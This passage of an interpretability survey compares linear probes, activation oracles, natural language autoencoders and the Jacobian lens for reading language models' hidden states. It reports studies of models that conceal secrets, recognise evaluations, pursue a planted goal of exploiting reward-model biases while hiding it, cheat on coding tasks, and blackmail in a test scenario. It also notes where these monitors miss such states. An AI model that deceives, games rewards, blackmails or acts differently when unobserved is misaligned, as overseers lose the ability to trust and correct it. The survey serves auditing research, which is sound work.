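3. How well can one do without the probe? Useful comparisons include random labels within each group of examples, random directions, a classifier that sees only the text, and the model's own answer probabilities.
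4. Does the test include cases where the likeliest rival explanation predicts a different result? For evaluation awareness, these could be tests that look like ordinary conversations and real requests that look like exams. For truth, they could be situations where the model's role calls for a false answer.
5. Does the probe work without changes where people intend to use it, and how often does it raise false alarms? Retraining the probe for each setting can hide the answer. Across 14 versions of a prompt, Jayabahu's retrained probes had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 with rivals, while a single fixed probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. On a harder version of the game, however, a fixed probe fell to 0.282 although retrained ones reached 1.000, so researchers should report both.
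6. If the claim is that the state affects behaviour, what happens when researchers change it? They should compare the effect with that of equally large random changes, and show that the output follows the state's value instead of always shifting towards the same answer.

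## Do readers trained on many states at once do better?

Nobody has labelled examples of a goal that a model acquired by accident, and many other states go unread because nobody thought to look for them. Researchers have therefore built tools that can read many states without new labels for each one. Activation oracles answer questions about a model's activations, natural language autoencoders describe them in a few short paragraphs, and the Jacobian lens lists the words that those activations make the model more likely to write. Researchers can also test how far reading generalises by trying these tools on states they were not trained on.

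### Asking questions about an activation

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies of several language models to answer questions about the originals' activations. The oracle's prompt contains a question and a placeholder token for each activation. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add the activation they want to study to the oracle's own activation at the placeholder:

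new activation = h + |h| × v / |v|

Here h is the oracle's own activation, v is the activation under study, and |h| and |v| are their lengths. If h has length 5 and v is (6, 8), which has length 10, the added vector is (3, 4). It is always as long as h, however long v is.

The million or so training examples came from three sources. About 64,000 were questions about the instructions in a system prompt, such as what tone the assistant should take. Another 336,000 were yes-or-no questions about a text's sentiment, tense and other properties, including whether statements from Marks and Tegmark's lists were true. The remaining 600,000 needed no labels, because the oracle only had to predict the words just before or after the activations. So truth was one of many things the oracle learned to read, and the experiments don't measure how much training on truth contributed.

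The oracles generalised to seven new classification tasks, such as identifying a sentence's language. A harder test used models that other researchers had fine-tuned to keep secrets. The oracles had not been trained on activations from any fine-tuned model, and the prompts didn't reveal the secrets.

| What the oracle had to recover | Accuracy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The user's gender, which the model assumes but denies knowing | 97% | 50% by guessing |
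| An encoded instruction that the model follows but won't reveal | 59% | 52% for the best earlier method using internals |
| A secret word that the model hints at but never says | 21% | 4% for the best earlier method using internals |
| Facts about invented people, learned in fine-tuning | about 14% | about 5% for an untrained oracle |

The secret word could be almost anything, so 21% is far better than guessing. But the oracle tends to give an answer even when its confidence is low, so an auditor who didn't know the word couldn't tell which answers to trust. The low score on invented people may come partly from the fine-tuned models the oracle was reading. They answered over 80% of open questions about these people correctly, but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions, so they may not have represented the facts robustly.

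Variety in training helped, with all three sources together giving the best results in 10 of 12 combinations of model and test. Karvonen and colleagues also kept the total at 400,000 examples while replacing many of the labelled ones with word prediction, and most scores still improved. On one of the three secrets, however, making the model continue a text that began with words like "The secret is" matched or beat every other method, without using activations.

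### Is the oracle reading the activation or rebuilding the text?

An oracle that has learned to predict nearby words might reconstruct the text from the activations and answer from the text alone. Its answers could be right but give a developer no information beyond what is in the transcript. To detect this, researchers need cases where the text is the same but the model's state should differ.

*Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a critique from March 2026, describes several such tests on Qwen3-32B. In one, the model worked on problems that were either complete or missing a necessary measurement. The researchers collected 54 fragments, such as "That means we only need to", that could appear in either case. For 53 of them, the oracle gave the same classification whether or not the problem was complete, and it never identified the missing measurement. Without a probe trained on the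 same fragments, it is unclear whether the activations contained the difference in a readable form.

Another test changed a mistake early in the model's reasoning so that the model later changed course for a different reason, but kept the words the same at the point where the oracle read the activations. Across 15 edited cases, whenever the oracle correctly updated its explanation, it repeated a keyword from just before that point. In the same critique, 49% of the oracle's answers on a varied set of problems were rated vague or generic.

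The oracle did detect something beyond the text when the researchers steered the model slightly towards talking like a pirate. The model's writing barely changed, and a language model reading it did not detect the shift. However, an artificially added direction may be easier to detect than a state that arises naturally.

Information already stored in the oracle is another source of confusion. Qwen models contain information about politically sensitive events that they refuse to discuss, and an oracle made from Qwen contains it too. The oracle sometimes revealed more of this information without any activations than with them. Researchers therefore need to compare an oracle's answers with those it gives to the same questions without activations.

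An oracle copied from a secretive model can also inherit its secrecy. Karvonen and colleagues built their oracles from the original models, before those models were trained to keep secrets. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* reports that an oracle built on the secretive model very rarely recovers that model's hidden word. Developers usually have earlier versions of a model, but they may not know which ones came before a harmful trait.

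Some of these faults may be fixable. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes using better conversational data, activations from several layers, and text that the model wrote itself. According to the paper, the largest gains will probably come from a better training task that needs no labels.

### Describing an activation without a question

An oracle can only answer the questions that somebody asks. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the question. Their method uses two modules, both made from the model under study. The verbalizer (V) turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor (R) tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training reduces the squared distance between the original activation, a, and the rebuilt one:

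loss = average of |a − R(V(a))|²

The researchers compare this error with the error from always guessing the average activation. If guessing gives an error of 0.5 and the modules reduce it to 0.15, they explain 1 − 0.15 / 0.5 = 70% of the variance. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, while the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which rewards descriptions that let the reconstructor rebuild the activation more accurately.

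This loss doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. In some early runs, the descriptions degenerated into garbled text even as reconstruction improved. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both modules on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at the end of a passage. After this training, the reconstructions explained 30 to 40% of the variance, and reinforcement learning raised the figure to between 60 and 80%. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the figure only slightly, so the modules don't seem to rely on a private code. But the descriptions started out as imitations of Opus 4.5's guesses, so sounding like a model's thoughts is not evidence that they are accurate.

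Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the descriptions on five tasks where they had reason to expect the activation to contain particular information. Scores improved during training, though sometimes only a little. On classification, for example, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. A language model reading the original text would probably do well on all five tasks, so the scores can't show whether the descriptions reveal anything that couldn't be learned from the text.

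The best evidence that these readers can do better comes from an investigation of Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes replied in Russian to a prompt written in English. The reader's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply, and even before the prompt's one plausible cue, the word "vodka". They suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers had not. The researchers didn't need to think of asking about the user's first language, and the training data independently supported the explanation.

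### Invented details and hidden beliefs

The descriptions often contain false details. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage didn't mention. Claims about a passage's general theme were more reliable than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. Removing a true claim harmed reconstruction more than removing a false one, but only on average. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as reconstruction improved.

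Researchers usually want to know what the model believes, and they can't check a claim about that by reading the passage, as they can with a claim about the passage itself. So for evaluation awareness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions changed when the model's belief should have changed. They took 50 random tokens from each response and flagged the response if the description of any token referred to an evaluation.

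On 10 of 16 evaluations, these readers flagged more than 5% of Opus 4.6's responses for evaluation awareness. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested. The readers flagged only 2 of 50 ordinary coding conversations, and both were about designing evaluations. Rewriting test prompts to be more realistic never increased the share of responses flagged, but it also removed some of the exam-like layout that misleads ordinary probes for evaluation awareness. Steering avoids this problem because it leaves the prompt unchanged, and it moved the share in the expected direction.

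The method can also miss awareness that is plain from the text. On a blackmail test, it flagged fewer responses than the number containing the model's own remarks about being tested, and descriptions of tokens right next to those remarks didn't mention a test. The percentages also depend on how many tokens the researchers sample. They are useful for comparing two sets of prompts, but a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model assigns a 20% probability to being tested.

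Editing a description can test whether it reflects something the model uses. In one experiment, the system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description of one token, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change. The edit didn't mention odd numbers as the answer, so it seems to have changed how the model represented the reward. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the model.

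They also tested the method on a model organism, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden goal. Its developers had trained it on documents about a fictional study of biases in reward models, which score answers during training. The developers then taught it to exploit those biases and hide that it was doing so. Auditing agents that could read the descriptions sometimes identified this goal without seeing any of the model's training data. Sparse autoencoders gave no reliable improvement.

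The verbalizer in this test began as a copy of the organism, so its weights already contained information about the fictional study. Its mentions of reward models may have come partly from those weights rather than from the activation. An auditor would benefit either way, but the result is weaker evidence that the goal can be read from activations. The result also depended on the layer, since descriptions from a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases but not reward models.

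### The words an activation leads to

The Jacobian lens needs neither labels nor a second language model. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, define it by the effect that an activation has, on average, on what the model writes at the current token or later. They calculate how a tiny change to each number in an activation would change the numbers at the end of the network. These rates of change form a matrix called the Jacobian. They average it over many tokens in 1,000 passages to get one matrix, J, for each layer. Leaving out a rescaling step, the lens is:

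word probabilities = softmax(W · J · a)

The matrix J converts the activation a into its average contribution to the final layer. W is the model's own last step, which gives every word in its vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose each activation had two numbers, and W · J gave "spider" the direction (1, 0) and "ant" the direction (0, 1). The activation (2, 1) would then give "spider" a score of 2 and "ant" a score of 1, which softmax converts to 73% and 27%.

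The lens therefore works like a large set of linear probes, one for each word or word piece in the vocabulary. Their directions come from the model's own computation instead of labelled examples. Averaging over many passages removes effects specific to one context, leaving words the model would tend to use if the occasion arose.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the activation's "spider" component for "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Swaps like this gave the expected new answer on 70% of 50 similar prompts.

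### Can a model put all its states into words?

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues argue that only a small part of a model's activity is in a form it can report. They call this part the J-space and define it as whatever a combination of a few lens directions, usually no more than 25, can reproduce. The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in activations, after subtracting what random directions would explain. They compare it to the "global workspace" in a theory of human consciousness, in which the brain makes a small selection of its information available to speech, reasoning and other processes. They take no position on whether language models have experiences.

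In one experiment, researchers asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the representation of each concept into a part inside the J-space, with 6 to 7% of the variance, and a much larger part outside it. When they swapped the inside part for another concept's, that concept became one of the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% when they made an equally large change by swapping the outside part. Some of this difference comes from the method, because they had chosen the lens directions for their effect on words.

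Given a passage in Spanish, the model named its language and a famous author who wrote in that language. After the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space, it answered "French" and named Victor Hugo. More surprisingly, the swap didn't disrupt two tasks that don't require a report. The model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed when a French sentence interrupted it. It was evidently using information about the language that the swap hadn't changed.

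Information about line length didn't appear in the J-space until the model needed to report it or reason with it. While the model was continuing a passage with a fixed line width, the lens showed no numbers, and swapping the directions for numbers didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked the model how long a line was, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

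A linear probe can read states like this one even when the lens can't, as it did with the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, so an empty reading from the lens is poor evidence that a state is absent. A state that a model can't currently report may still be decodable.

This also matters for questioning a model about a hidden goal. The line-length experiment is encouraging because asking the question brought the information into a form the model could report. But a habit of cheating might be as automatic as the line breaks, and asking about it might not bring it into the J-space. If the model then denied cheating, the denial would be sincere. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues similarly warn that misbehaviour could become practised enough to bypass the J-space.

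However, the boundary of the J-space depends partly on the lens, which has directions only for single tokens. "Prompt injection" therefore appears as two separate words, and a concept with no short name may not appear at all, even though the model might be able to describe it in a sentence. Also, 10% of the variance does not mean 10% of the model's states, because a state can take up little of the activation and still have a large effect on behaviour.

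When misbehaviour does pass through the J-space, the lens can reveal it early. In a blackmail test, the lens showed "leverage" and "threat", along with "fake" and "fictional", while Sonnet 4.5 was still processing the emails. After the researchers removed the directions for words related to testing, the share of responses that identified the scenario as a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail rose from none of 180 responses to 13. This suggests that the model's recognition of the test affected its behaviour, although removing the same number of unrelated directions would be a useful comparison.

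The lens also revealed signs of planted traits on ordinary prompts. In a model organism trained to write what reward models score highly, "reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens's readouts at the start of replies, even to simple arithmetic questions, but never in a comparison model. In a second organism, which had learned to cheat on coding tasks, "fake" and "secretly" appeared as it began to answer harmless coding requests. But those words had already become common after training on synthetic documents about cheating, before reinforcement learning taught the model to cheat, so they may partly reflect the documents' subject rather than an intention to deceive.

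### How do these tools compare with linear probes?

| Method | Labels needed | Cost | Main weakness | What it can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Examples of the state itself | Very low | May detect something that merely goes with the state | One chosen state |
| Activation oracle | About 400,000 for general training, none for a new state | About 10 GPU-hours to train for an 8-billion-parameter model, 90 for one with 70 billion | Vague or confident wrong answers | Anything someone thinks to ask about |
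| Natural language autoencoder | None, but training starts from another model's summaries | About 580 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning for a 27-billion-parameter model | Invented details | Whatever fits in a short description |
| Jacobian lens | None | One pass over 1,000 short passages, then one matrix multiplication per layer | Some lists of words make no sense | Concepts with a one-token name |

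There is little direct evidence about which method reads a given state best. In the critique of activation oracles, an oracle detected sycophantic answers with an AUROC of 0.60, while a linear probe scored 0.77. But the researchers scored the probe on its own training examples, so its advantage may not be real. The newer tools can produce a reading of a hidden goal without labels, but researchers still need labels to measure how often such readings are right.

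For a state that researchers can label, a linear probe is still the better monitor. It gives a score with a measurable error rate, and it takes little enough compute to run on every token. A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would mean generating five million tokens. The newer tools are more useful for finding states that nobody had thought to look for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the autoencoder's descriptions to suggest explanations, which they then test by other means. Once a description or a list of words suggests a state, researchers can try to construct labelled examples of it and train a probe.
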